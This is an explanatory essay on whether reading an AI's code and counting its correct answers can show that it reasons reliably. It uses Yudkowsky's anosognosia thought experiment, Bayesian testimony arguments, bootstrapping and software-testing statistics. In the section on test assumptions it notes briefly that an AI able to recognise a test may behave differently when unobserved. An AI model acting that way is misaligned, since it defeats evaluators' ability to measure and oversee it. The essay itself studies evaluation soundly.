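# Can Reading an AI's Code and Watching Its Performance Show That It Reasons Reliably?

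## What does it mean to check an AI by reading its code and watching its answers?

Examiners can test whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system reasons well in two broad ways. They can read its code and inspect whatever else determines its behaviour, or they can ask it questions and count the right answers. Engineers have long used both methods on ordinary software. The results of both are harder to interpret when the system makes a statement that the examiners cannot check, because they must then decide how far their earlier evidence applies to that statement.

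Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, explored this difficulty through a thought experiment in a July 2009 online post, "The Strangest Thing An AI Could Tell You". He started from anosognosia, a condition in which brain damage leaves patients unable to recognise their own disability. One woman lost the use of her left arm after a stroke and insisted that the arm was her daughter's. When the doctor asked why her own wedding ring was on it, she said that her daughter had borrowed the ring. Yudkowsky called the mechanism behind such answers the "absolute denial macro", a macro being a stored routine that a program can call. He suggested that all humans might share a similar blind spot for some fact as obvious as a paralysed arm, with no unaffected person to point it out.

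An AI could play the doctor, if anyone believed it. Yudkowsky therefore gave the builder of his imaginary AI a long list of reasons for confidence:

- The builder wrote the source code personally.
- As far as inspection can tell, the AI has nothing equivalent to the denial macro, and no damage at a single point could produce one. It also has no function for rationalisation, the invention of reasons for a conclusion already fixed.
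- It contains redundant subsystems of different designs, so that when one makes a mistake two others catch it.
- Its thoughts, so far as the builder can read them, show no intention to deceive and an explicit goal of telling the builder the truth.
- It has claimed 99% certainty on a couple of hundred occasions, and the builder knows of exactly two on which it was wrong.

Then the AI says it is 99.9% sure of something incredible. It has seen the thing with its own cameras and confirmed it from a hundred other sources, and it says human brains are built to deny it. Yudkowsky asked his readers for the craziest statement they would accept on these terms. Many of the more than six hundred comments were jokes or science fiction plots, but a few examined the list of reasons.

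### Looking inside and looking at answers

Everything on that list except the record of past claims comes from white-box inspection, which means examining a system's code, its weights (the numbers learned in training) or its internal activity. Source code is the program text that people or machines write. In Yudkowsky's story it contains the AI's whole way of thinking, so reading it shows how the AI thinks. In a modern AI the source code is short and consists mostly of instructions for running the weights, which store most of the system's knowledge and determine most of its behavior.

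The record of past claims comes from black-box testing, which judges a system only by its answers to chosen inputs. Most published scores for AI systems come from such tests. NIST, the American standards agency, describes AI evaluations as sets of tasks that correspond to real-world problems, with automatic grading functions that score a model's performance at scale. Grading requires knowing which answers are right, but not how the model arrived at them.

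Test results can support claims about a system's reliability and its calibration. Reliability is the probability of a correct answer on questions drawn from a stated range, and a reliability figure means little without that range. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the system is right, so that claims made with 99% confidence are true 99% of the time. A system can be calibrated without being reliable. For example, a program that answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin and reports 50% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated but useless as an adviser. Yudkowsky's AI does well on both measures, since two errors in two hundred is the rate expected at 99% confidence, although a record of that length proves less than it seems to.

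White-box inspection also needs a standard to check the code against. The strictest is a specification, an exact statement of what a system must do, which lets a mathematician or another program prove the system correct. Yudkowsky's builder has no specification, only a design and the impression that the AI follows it. One commenter pointed out that every piece of a program may do what its programmer intended while the whole fails to do what people wanted it for. The commenter's example was an AI that thinks exactly as its designer intended but turns out to be dumb, because the designer misunderstood what clever thinking involves. An inspector who compared that AI's code with the design would find no fault in the code.

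### Tails and the stock market

The most useful exchange began with one of Yudkowsky's own answers, which he posted among the comments: he would believe the AI if it said that all human beings have tails. Perhaps our ancestors lost the part of the brain that controls the tail and kept the tail itself. (He would not have believed that 2 + 2 = 3.)

A sceptic replied by comparing two explanations. One was that humans really do have tails. The other was that the AI was a glorified chatbot that jumbled sentences at random, and its builder had produced the famous 99% record by feeding it the answers along with the questions. The builder had worked on it for years and had every motive for self-deception. The sceptic thought the second explanation much more likely.

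Someone objected that a competent builder would have tested the AI on questions whose answers nobody knew in advance. The sceptic accepted this for the sake of argument, because the argument only compared two of the builder's beliefs, that the tests were sound and that people have no tails. The sceptic said that the belief about the tests was weaker, so the builder should give it up first if the two conflicted. The sceptic added that this would still be true if the testing were more thorough, or if an alien or a god took the AI's place.

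The best counterexample in the thread was to the claim that no amount of testing could help. Suppose that the AI gathers information online and beats the stock market for months, while its builder reads webcomics and watches the fund grow. To maintain that the AI is a sham, the builder would have to conclude that they had made the investments themselves, with no memory of doing so. On this view, it is as hard to fool oneself about some successes as it is to believe the AI's statement. Yudkowsky answered that the builder could rule out the chatbot theory, having seen both the code and the performance. The sceptical reply was that the builder has also seen that people don't have tails, and anyone willing to call that a hallucination should be even more willing to call the audit one.

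So far the argument had mostly been about whether the AI was a fraud. About five years later, another commenter pointed out that there are many possibilities between a fraud and a sound reasoner. An AI that profits on the stock market must have some intelligence, but it could be intelligent about shares and still have a flaw that produces stupid results about tails. The builder would then be deluded only about how many subjects the AI can think about. The commenter considered this especially likely if the builder had examined the code and "proven" that the AI reasons perfectly, because whatever the builder missed might happen to affect its conclusions about tails but not about the stock market. The person being replied to did not disagree, and said the earlier comment had never depended on assuming that an AI must be either a chatbot or infallible.

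This last argument is the strongest in the exchange because it works even if nearly all of the evidence on the builder's list is genuine, including the tests and the profits. The AI need only have a subject-specific flaw, a defect that spoils its reasoning about some subjects but not others. For example, the AI might use one routine to forecast prices and another, which contains an error, to judge what human beings can perceive. Trading would never expose the error, since nothing in the market depends on it. The hundred confirming sources would not expose it either if the AI interpreted them all with the same faulty routine.

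One programmer in the discussion thought flaws like this were rare. Most of the bugs the programmer had found were obvious right away, and only a very particular kind of bug can change the output in ways that matter and still survive the first few tests. That is a fair point about bugs in general, but the first few tests remove the obvious ones, so any bugs left in an AI with a long record of success are mostly of that particular kind. Years later, the programmer returned to the thread to concede that checking for bugs is more fallible than the original comment had implied, and mentioned still having to clean up software from that period.

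The AI's own explanation creates a further problem, because it requires the builder to accept that human brains can be blind to obvious facts. Another commenter observed that if so, the builder might equally well be blind to faults in the AI, and would have read the code and audited the results without seeing how bad they were. The two kinds of blindness would feel the same to the builder. The more seriously the builder takes the AI's theory of human denial, the less reason the inspection gives to believe it.

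### Three meanings of "it reasons reliably"

Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify what the evidence is supposed to show. "This AI reasons reliably" can mean that the AI is usually right, that it is right in every subject, or that it is right about the particular claim we are considering. People switch between these meanings without noticing, and a small invented example shows how much they differ.

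An AI can be usually right without being right in every subject. Suppose an AI answers questions in a hundred subjects, equally often in each, and is always right in ninety-nine of them and always wrong in the other. Its overall reliability is 99%, and if it attaches 99% confidence to every answer, its overall calibration is perfect. If we ask it two questions in each subject, two of its two hundred answers will be wrong, which is about the record that Yudkowsky's builder found so impressive. Yet in the bad subject its reliability is zero, and its 99% confidence there is worthless.

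A careful examiner might notice that both errors fell in the same subject, but only if the test includes that subject. Tails are especially hard to test because, according to the AI, humans cannot perceive the fact in question, so no human grader could have correctly marked an answer about it. If the AI had brought up tails during testing, the builder would have recorded a third error.

An AI that was 99% reliable in each subject could still be wrong about the claim at hand. One in a hundred of its answers would be false, and a claim that stands out as incredible is hardly a random pick from everything the AI says. A commenter went further and argued that some claims are so implausible that a fault in the AI will always be a better explanation. The AI's figure of 99.9% cannot settle the question, because the AI computed it with the reasoning that is in doubt, and because, as *Confidence levels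 inside and outside an argument* explains, the confidence an argument gives in its conclusion differs from confidence in the argument itself.

So the builder has good evidence that the AI is usually right, at least about the sorts of things it has been asked. Its success in the stock market is very hard to dismiss, but that is only one subject. To conclude tails, the builder needs some reason to think that the AI's competence in the tested subjects extends to this one. Of the evidence on the list, only what comes from looking inside the AI could supply that reason.

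### Reliance, trust and the systems of 2026

Yudkowsky wrote of reasons to trust the AI, but philosophers often distinguish trust from reliance, which the everyday word "trust" also covers. Following the philosopher Annette Baier, Koskinen (2023) says in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that people can be betrayed by those they trust, but only disappointed by what they merely rely on. A scientist trusts a colleague not to invent data, and can hold the colleague responsible for doing so. AI systems cannot take responsibility for what they do, so in Koskinen's view scientists can rely on them but cannot trust them. Some philosophers use a less demanding notion of trust that extends to machines, and one of them gives the example of a climber who trusts a rope.

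Yudkowsky's AI is a harder case than a rope because it has goals and might in principle have set out to deceive, so its builder looked for an intention to lie. But honesty is of limited help, because an honest speaker can still be wrong. The woman with the paralysed arm honestly said what her damaged brain led her to believe. An AI with a subject-specific flaw would likewise report its mistake about tails sincerely, and an inspector who searched its thoughts for deceit would find none. Whether to believe the AI is a question of reliance, that is, of whether its reasoning works on this subject.

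Koskinen also reconstructs the rule by which scientists justify relying on complicated instruments. A researcher may use a device without understanding it, provided that somebody trustworthy understands how it works and takes responsibility for it. In the 2009 story, that person is the builder. The developers of 2026 AI systems are not in quite the same position, because the systems' behaviour is learned, not written by hand. The developers write a fairly short program and a training procedure, and training sets the weights. NIST notes that developers have increasingly turned to reinforcement learning for complex work such as software development. This method rewards a model for succeeding at a task without specifying how to do it.

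This makes the builder's list less useful for checking current systems. A developer can read every line of a current system's source code and learn very little about whether it has anything like a denial macro, because such a mechanism would be a pattern among billions of numbers, and no programmer would have written it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives inspectors something like the visible thoughts in the story, but the weights produce that text just as they produce the answer. Koskinen describes the computations in many AI applications as too fast and too complex for any human to fully grasp how they reach their results, and calls scientists' reliance on them blind. Yudkowsky's builder could see far more of how the AI worked, and could still have missed the flaw about tails.

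## How surprising a claim should you accept from an AI that has passed every check?

One commenter on the 2009 post proposed a limit on what an AI could persuade its builder to believe. However well the AI has performed, it might still be wrong, because the builder might have made a mistake in checking it. The less plausible a statement is, the more seriously the builder must take that possibility. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, requires this whenever a fault in the AI would explain the statement better than its truth would. The commenter concluded that nobody can accept a claim less plausible than a fault in the AI. Because people are bad at writing correct software and overconfident about it, the chance of a fault is never tiny, so we could never believe an AI that told us something very surprising.

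On this view, a builder who thinks there is a 1% chance that the AI has a fault should reject any of its claims that seemed less than 1% likely beforehand. This rule excludes extremely improbable claims, but it also excludes much of what would make an unusually intelligent adviser worth having.

### Hume's witnesses and Laplace's lottery

The Scottish philosopher David Hume set a similar limit for human witnesses in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He held that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. If someone told Hume that a dead man had come back to life, he would compare the probability that the speaker was lying or mistaken with the probability that the man had really revived, and reject the less probable explanation.

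This rule can lead a careful person to reject the truth. Hume gave the example of an Indian prince who had known only a warm climate and refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince had reasoned correctly.

In *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), the philosopher of science John Earman argues that no reading of Hume's maxim is both true and interesting. If we compare the two possibilities after hearing the witness, the maxim means that we should believe in the miracle if the testimony has made it more probable than not, which nobody disputes. If we instead compare the witness's error rate with how probable the event seemed beforehand, the maxim has counterexamples. Hume's contemporary Richard Price gave one, in which a witness who is right ten times for every time he is wrong reports an event that had a one in a million chance of happening. The witness was far more likely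 to be wrong than the event was to happen, yet Price held that the odds are now ten to one that it happened. He pointed out that we believe reports of very improbable events all the time, often on slight testimony.

The commenter's limit can be read in the same two ways. The commenter seems to intend the second, because they derived the limit from how badly people write software, which the builder could estimate before the AI said anything. Price's objection therefore applies to the limit.

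Price was right about some events and wrong about others, as two examples from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace show. In both, the witness deceives one time in ten and the event had a one in a thousand chance. In the first example, somebody draws one ticket from a thousand and the witness announces number 79. Laplace calculated a probability of 9/10 that 79 really came up, which equals the witness's general reliability. In the second, somebody draws a ball from an urn of 999 black balls and one white one, and the witness announces that the ball is white. The probability that it really is white is 9/1008, a little under 1%.

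The witnesses are equally honest and the events equally rare, but a liar has different options. Someone who lies about the ticket has 999 false numbers to choose from and will seldom choose 79, while someone who lies about a black ball can only say that it was white.

### The rule for an AI

The rule for the AI uses three probabilities. Let *p* be the probability that the builder gave the claim before hearing it from the AI. Let *e* be the probability that the AI has a relevant flaw, meaning anything that could make it wrong on this subject, including a faulty camera. Let *f* be the probability that an AI with such a flaw would make this particular claim if it were false.

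Two assumptions keep the algebra short: a sound AI asserts the claim only if it is true, and any AI, sound or flawed, asserts it if it is true. The builder can then hear the claim in two ways. The claim may be true, which has probability *p*, and in that case the AI is certain to assert it. Or the claim may be false, which has probability 1 − *p*, and in that case the AI asserts it only if it has a flaw and the flaw happens to produce this falsehood. The chance of that is *e* times *f*. Bayes' rule divides the first possibility by the sum of both:

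$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{asserted}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,e f}$$

For example, suppose the builder gave the claim a one in a million chance of being true and thinks there is a 1% chance that the AI has a relevant flaw. The table shows how much the result depends on *f*. The last column gives the probability that the AI is flawed, given that it has made the claim.

| *f* | Claim is true | AI is flawed |
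|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 1% | 99% |
| one in 100,000 | 91% | 10% |

The commenter was right that a strange claim should make the builder more suspicious of the AI. Even in the bottom row, the probability of a flaw rises from 1% to 10%. But the claim becomes more probable than not once *p* exceeds roughly *ef*, and the commenter compared *p* with *e* alone. That comparison is correct only if a broken AI would be certain to make this particular claim, as Laplace's liar with the black ball was certain to say "white". If a broken AI could have said a hundred thousand other things instead, the commenter's ceiling is far too strict.

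The builder also has to estimate *p*, using everything they know except the AI's testimony. Earman suggests that the Indian prince should have found solid water a little less incredible, because he must have seen molten metal turn solid as it cooled. Anosognosia similarly makes the tails less incredible, because it shows that a brain can deny an obvious fact about its own body. But one commenter asked whether the tail has mass, whether blood flows through it and whether it hurts to cut it off. The more effects a tail would have, the more the brain would have to hide, and the smaller *p* becomes.

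### What would a broken AI say?

Laplace also considered a witness with a stake in the result. If the witness has bet on ticket 79, a lie is much more likely to be "79" than any other number. Laplace supposed that the witness would say "79" in one lie out of nine. The probability that 79 came up then falls from 90% to 7.5%, although this witness lies no more often than one with no stake.

Hume thought that reports of miracles usually came from witnesses of this sort. In the second part of his essay, he complained that no miracle in history had enough witnesses of unquestioned good sense and learning to rule out delusion. In Earman's version of the argument, religious enthusiasts are quite likely to report a miracle that did not happen, because others have deceived them or because they hope to convert people. Earman objects that Hume never showed this to be true of every such witness, and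 that one would have to investigate particular cases.

An AI could have a systematic bias of the same kind. If its training had rewarded answers that people found profound, and people were most impressed by hearing about their own blind spots, a flaw in that AI would tend to produce claims about human denial. The way the builder asks also matters. An AI that knows nothing about tails may well say yes half the time if it has to answer yes or no, but it would be very unlikely to bring up tails unprompted. And if the AI makes thousands of statements a day and the builder considers only the strangest, *f* has to cover every occasion on which the AI might have made this claim.

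A more specific claim has a smaller *p* as well as a smaller *f*, so being specific doesn't by itself make the claim more credible. Suppose that the flaw makes the AI announce an invisible body part, picked at random from a thousand equally unlikely candidates. Then *f* is one in a thousand for tails. But if the builder puts the chance that humans have any invisible body part at one in a million, the chance for tails is only one in a billion. The formula then gives tails a probability of about one in ten thousand, the same as in the top row of the table. Laplace's lottery avoids this problem because some ticket has to win, whereas humans may well have no invisible body parts. A small *f* helps the AI's case only to the extent that its flaw would usually have led to other kinds of mistake, such as wrong dates or bad price forecasts.

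Assuming that any AI would assert the claim if it were true is also generous. A very knowledgeable AI might have thousands of astonishing truths to choose from. If it had only a 1% chance of mentioning tails when people did have them, the 91% in the bottom row would drop to about 9%.

### Claims that undermine the audit

Some claims would, if true, remove the builder's reasons for listening to the AI. In one joke answer from the 2009 thread, the builder cannot program, does not own a computer and is talking to a bowl of cereal. If so, the builder never read source code or counted right answers, and the memory of doing so is a delusion. Another commenter made the same objection to a more serious suggestion, arguing that if it were true, the builder's memories of examining the AI would no longer be evidence that the AI was reliable.

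This matters to the formula because we can no longer assume that the AI would assert the claim if it were true. There is no reason to expect the truth from a bowl of cereal. The chance that it would come out with this particular truth is presumably no better than the chance that a flawed AI would come out with it as a falsehood, which is *f*. The *p* in both places then becomes *pf*, so *f* cancels out:

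$$\frac{pf}{pf + (1-p)\,ef} = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,e}$$

This is the commenter's original ceiling, so the commenter was right about claims that completely undermine the audit. For these claims, it makes no difference how many other things a broken AI might have said.

The tail claim does much less damage to the evidence for trusting the AI. It requires only one blind spot, and a person with one could still correctly remember what was on a screen, unless the blind spot also covers faults in the AI. Yudkowsky's refusal to believe that 2 + 2 = 3 is easier to defend, because a builder who gave up elementary arithmetic could not work out how strongly the AI's record supported trusting it.

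### Checking a source against itself

Philosophers have long worried about using a source of beliefs to check itself. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid compared this to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts. The philosopher William Alston later named the problem "epistemic circularity".

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, imagined trying to show that sense perception is reliable by collecting a large sample of perceptual beliefs, such as the belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and counting how many were true. To check that belief, somebody has to look, examine a photograph, or read the output of an instrument that analysed the photograph. However much equipment we add, somebody eventually has to use their senses. We therefore have to rely on the conclusion, that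 sense perception is reliable, in order to accept the premises. Alston called this epistemic circularity. It differs from logical circularity because the conclusion is not itself one of the premises. He called a source of belief basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability takes premises from that same source, and he thought it plausible that memory and reasoning are basic too.

An AI's builder can usually compare its answers with other evidence, so the AI is not a basic source for the builder. But the comparison doesn't test the AI's reliability if the other evidence also comes from the AI. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who believes her fuel gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. She often records both the gauge's reading and the amount of fuel in the tank, but she gets the amount from the gauge. The two always match, so she concludes that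 the gauge is reliable. Vogel called this bootstrapping. A developer would make the same mistake by grading an AI's test against the AI's own answers, since the AI would get full marks even if those answers were wrong.

*Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?* describes a version of the problem with coloured cards. A card looks red, so I conclude that it is red, and therefore that it is the colour it looks. After enough cards, I conclude that my colour vision is reliable. Stewart Cohen, who has written about why this reasoning seems too easy, concedes that it provides a little evidence, because the colours might have seemed unstable but did not. But if red things always looked green to me, there is no reason to think the test would reveal it. An AI could have an equally consistent flaw in one subject, and asking it the same question many times would not reveal that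 flaw either.

It is hard to say what Roxanne did wrong. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable enough source, whether or not the believer knows that the source is reliable. If the gauge does work, every step of Roxanne's reasoning meets this standard, and she ends up knowing that the gauge works. Vogel took this as a reason to reject reliabilism. Cohen extended the objection to every theory on which a source can give us knowledge before we know that it is reliable. The obvious remedy, requiring us to establish a source's reliability first, would leave us knowing nothing, because we would need a second source to establish the reliability of the first, then a third for the second, and would soon run out of sources.

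Alston accepted that an epistemically circular argument can justify its conclusion if the source really is reliable. He took little comfort from this, since one can say the same of crystal balls. *Selected Papers in Honor of William P. Alston* (2016) describes his position as divided, because he also thought that circular arguments could never give our beliefs about basic sources a certain desirable status.

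The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two further replies that are more useful to the builder. The first is that circular arguments don't persuade, because anyone who doubts the gauge will also doubt its readings. The second is that they cannot remove a doubt we already have a reason for. Roxanne had no particular reason to distrust her gauge, but the AI has just told the builder that people have tails, which is an excellent reason to distrust the AI. Nothing else it says can remove that doubt, including its explanation of why humans would refuse to believe the claim. The builder needs evidence from a source to which the doubt does not apply. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, sets a related limit on what a formal system can prove about its own proofs.

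### Successes that are hard to imagine

If Alston is right, every test is somewhat circular, because the builder has to rely on perception and memory to know the result. But the AI in the story described only one delusion, not a general failure of human perception. A test is good if the builder would need a much larger delusion than that to imagine its success. The stock-market fund from the 2009 thread is such a test, because the bank records the balance, other people can read the record, and the builder can buy a house with the money.

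The AI can also be tested on questions whose answers the builder does not know in advance and so cannot feed to it by accident. For example, a stranger could multiply two long prime numbers and give the AI only the product. If the AI finds the two primes, anyone with a computer can confirm the answer. Or the AI could predict a measurement that a laboratory will make next month, and a lawyer could hold the prediction. The builder's impression that the code has no function for rationalisation is much weaker evidence, because it is one person's judgement and wishful thinking could produce it.

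Passing such tests can make it nearly impossible to believe that the AI is a sham. But it lowers *e* only for flaws that would have made the AI fail.

### How small can *e* be?

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied a similar problem in estimates of catastrophic risk. When a report gives the probability of a catastrophe as one in a billion, that figure is correct only if the argument in the report is sound. Let *r* be the report's figure, *q* the chance that its argument is flawed, and *c* the chance of catastrophe if it is. The probability we want is then

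$$r(1-q) + cq$$

Suppose that *q* and *c* are both one in a thousand. The probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same criticism of a physicist who, in a talk, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, below 10⁻⁴⁰, even though the chance of a mistake in the estimate is far greater than that.

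An audit that finds an AI sound is itself an argument that may be flawed, and Ord and colleagues collected evidence of how common flaws are. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many errors never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of serious flaws is presumably higher. Software is a closer comparison. A simple, widely used search routine in the standard libraries of the programming language Java had a bug that went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only when searching very large lists.

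High stakes do not seem to prevent such mistakes. An earlier American accelerator ran for five years before two researchers noticed a significant gap in its safety argument. The argument relied on the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. Part of the safety case also needed around thirty steps, and Ord and colleagues calculated that even a one in ten thousand chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

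They did not think this made the problem hopeless. A second argument that does not depend on the first leaves less room for error, and they praised a later safety analysis of black holes for using three arguments, each of which would still apply if the ones before it failed. But reducing the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million is hard, and the builder may need to do it. Suppose again that the claim had a one in a million chance of being true beforehand, and that a flawed AI would make it 1% of the time. The builder has to get *e* down to one in ten thousand to give the claim even odds, and to about one in a million to be 99% sure of it. In the tails example, *e* is the chance of a flaw in how the AI reasons about human bodies and what people can perceive, so evidence from other subjects helps only if a flaw of that kind would have shown up there.

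## How much does a record of correct answers prove?

The builder knows of two errors in about 200 claims that the AI made with 99% certainty. That is an error rate of 1%, but an AI with a considerably higher or lower true rate could have produced the same record by chance. Statisticians describe this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value at least a stated percentage of the time, usually 95%.

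For two errors in 200 claims, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. An AI that was wrong 3.6% of the time would have about a one in forty chance of making two errors or fewer, and one that was wrong 0.12% of the time would have about the same chance of making two or more. So the builder's AI might be wrong as rarely as once in 800 claims or as often as once in 28.

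The claim about tails came with 99.9% certainty, though, and the record is only weak evidence about claims of that kind. If the AI has never claimed 99.9% certainty before, the builder has no data on how often it is right when it does. If the builder uses the old claims as a guide anyway, even the favourable end of the interval gives an error rate slightly above the 0.1% that 99.9% certainty implies. This doesn't count against the AI, because it gave only 99% certainty for the earlier claims.

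### The rule of three

Suppose the builder wants direct evidence for the higher figure and asks new questions until the record is long enough. The best possible result is that the AI never makes a mistake. If it errs with probability *p* on each question, it answers one question correctly with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* questions in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The builder can then rule out, at 95% confidence, every error rate that would make a perfect score less than 5% likely. The borderline rate satisfies

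$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, which leaves

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, the builder needs about 3,000 questions without an error to support an error rate below 0.1%. One mistake raises the number to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300.

A higher level of confidence requires more trials to establish the same limit on the failure rate. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested small language models on many versions of the same school maths problems. They used 99% intervals, which change the 3 in the formula to about 5.3. So when a model made no mistakes in a million trials, they could say only that its failure rate was below 0.00053%, or about five in a million.

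### What the rule takes for granted

A modern AI can answer three thousand questions quickly, but the assumptions behind the rule are much harder to satisfy. The tester must draw the questions at random from those that will matter, the outcomes must be independent, the AI must not change, and somebody must mark the answers correctly.

Builders tend to test an AI with the questions they can think of, which are not a random sample of the questions it will face in use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warned that a program's reliability figure applies only to a particular environment. The same operating system, for example, can be much more reliable at one site than at another. An AI that can recognise a test may also behave differently when it is not being tested.

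The maths problems in Kim and colleagues' study show how much the choice of questions can matter. In one problem, half of a juggler's balls are golf balls, a given fraction of the golf balls are blue, and the model must work out how many are blue. The researchers varied the numbers, and about 82% of the failures of one model, gpt-oss-20b, came when the fraction was 2/7. One of its answers gave 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. A tester who left out that fraction would have missed most of the model's failures and had no reason to suspect it.

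Test results are not independent when a tester counts ten rewordings of one question as ten tests. If the AI gives the same answer whatever the wording, 3,000 such trials contain only 300 real tests, and a perfect score supports an error rate below 1%, not 0.1%. In practice the answers may agree only some of the time, and if the correlation between outcomes within each group of ten is 0.5, the 3,000 trials are worth about 545 independent ones. Rewordings mainly test sensitivity to wording. This has some value, because *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that innocent changes of wording can alter the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude.

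A builder can easily break the requirement that the AI stay the same by trying to improve it. If the builder had corrected the AI after each of its two errors, most of the record might belong to versions that no longer exist. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad repair can make a program. They saw only one way to become confident in a repair, which was to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure caused by the repair. Retraining a modern AI raises the same worry on a larger scale, because it changes weights that the AI may use in many subjects.

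Yudkowsky's builder knows of two errors, but the AI may have made more. If the builder notices only half of the AI's errors, the likely total is four. A run of 3,000 answers with no error noticed would then support an error rate below 0.2%, because half the errors would have gone unnoticed. In general, if the person marking the answers notices a fraction *d* of errors, a run of *n* answers with no error noticed supports an error rate below 3/(*nd*). If the marker shares the AI's mistake, *d* is zero and there is no bound.

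Published tests have this problem too. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work on a popular set of school maths problems, in which leading models still failed on about 0.1% of the questions after researchers had corrected errors in the answer key. To measure failure rates that low, the key must be wrong on far fewer than one in a thousand questions. That may be achievable for school maths, but it would be hard for history or medicine.

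### Spreading the questions over subjects

Even if all of these assumptions hold, the rule of three gives a bound on the average error rate over the whole range of questions. Suppose the builder's 200 questions cover 20 subjects, with ten questions in each. The AI never errs in nineteen subjects but is wrong 20% of the time in the other. We should expect two errors in 200, exactly as in the story. But the chance that the AI gets all ten questions right in its bad subject is

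$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.107,$$

or about 11%. In that case the builder would see a perfect score and have no hint of the problem.

Ten correct answers in one subject show, with 95% confidence, only that the AI errs less than about 26% of the time there. (The rule of three, which is less accurate for small samples, gives 30%.) To support an error rate below 0.1% in every subject, the builder would need about 3,000 error-free answers in each, or 60,000 altogether. But each of the twenty bounds would have its own 5% chance of being wrong. For 95% confidence in all twenty at once, the usual correction roughly doubles the total to 120,000.

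Dividing knowledge into twenty subjects also favors the AI. Human anatomy might count as one subject, but a flaw could affect only questions about tails. Suppose the AI is always wrong about a topic that makes up one in 2,000 of the questions people ask, and right about everything else. Its overall error rate is 0.05%, which meets the 0.1% standard, and it has about a 22% chance of a perfect score on 3,000 random questions.

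A subject that the builder never samples gets no bound from the statistics, however many questions the AI answers elsewhere.

### Lessons from aircraft software

Engineers faced a more extreme version of the counting problem when computers began to control aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Limits this strict matter across a fleet. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at a rate of one failure in a billion hours, 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one failure over thirty years.

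Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long it would take to see such a system fail once. The expected wait is 1,141,550 years when testing one copy, and still 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at the same time. Even then, one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

Littlewood and Strigini then asked whether testers could predict a program's reliability from the rate at which they find and remove bugs. In an earlier experiment, researchers removed six bugs from a program one by one, and its failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required standard after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Testing tends to expose the most troublesome bugs early, so each further improvement takes longer. They cite data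 from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Yudkowsky's builder relied on redundancy, designing subsystems that would catch each other's mistakes, but how much this helps depends on whether the subsystems fail independently. For example, three versions of a program might run once a second and vote on the result, with each version failing once in a million runs. If they fail independently, Butler and Finelli calculated, the chance that two fail together within an hour is about one in a hundred million. If they don't, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

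An experiment by Knight and Leveson gives reason to doubt that the AI's subsystems fail independently. They had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. The AI's subsystems might likewise all do badly on the same subject even if their designs differ, especially since they had the same builder.

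Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about testing by another route. They asked what somebody who began with no opinion about a program's reliability should expect after it had run for a time *t*₀ without failing. On their way of representing ignorance, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. An even chance of a billion hours without a failure would require a billion hours of testing. Anyone who tests for only 1,000 hours and then expects a million must have more or less believed in the million before testing.

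The builder might justify such a belief by pointing to earlier successes. Littlewood and Strigini considered this kind of argument for development methods. If a method has produced *n* successful systems out of *n*, and we began with no opinion about it, the probability that the next one will succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A builder whose first ten AIs were all sound would therefore have a one in twelve chance of failing with the eleventh. This estimate also assumes that the new AI resembles the old ones, which is doubtful if it is the first to talk about tails.

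Some of these obstacles are smaller for an AI that answers questions. Butler and Finelli's worst figures apply to flight controls, which process several inputs every second and must not fail on any of them. They conceded that testing is feasible for a system that rarely receives inputs and can be tested quickly. If the system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 16 days instead of a million years. An AI also doesn't need to make a billion incredible claims, and developers can run many copies in parallel.

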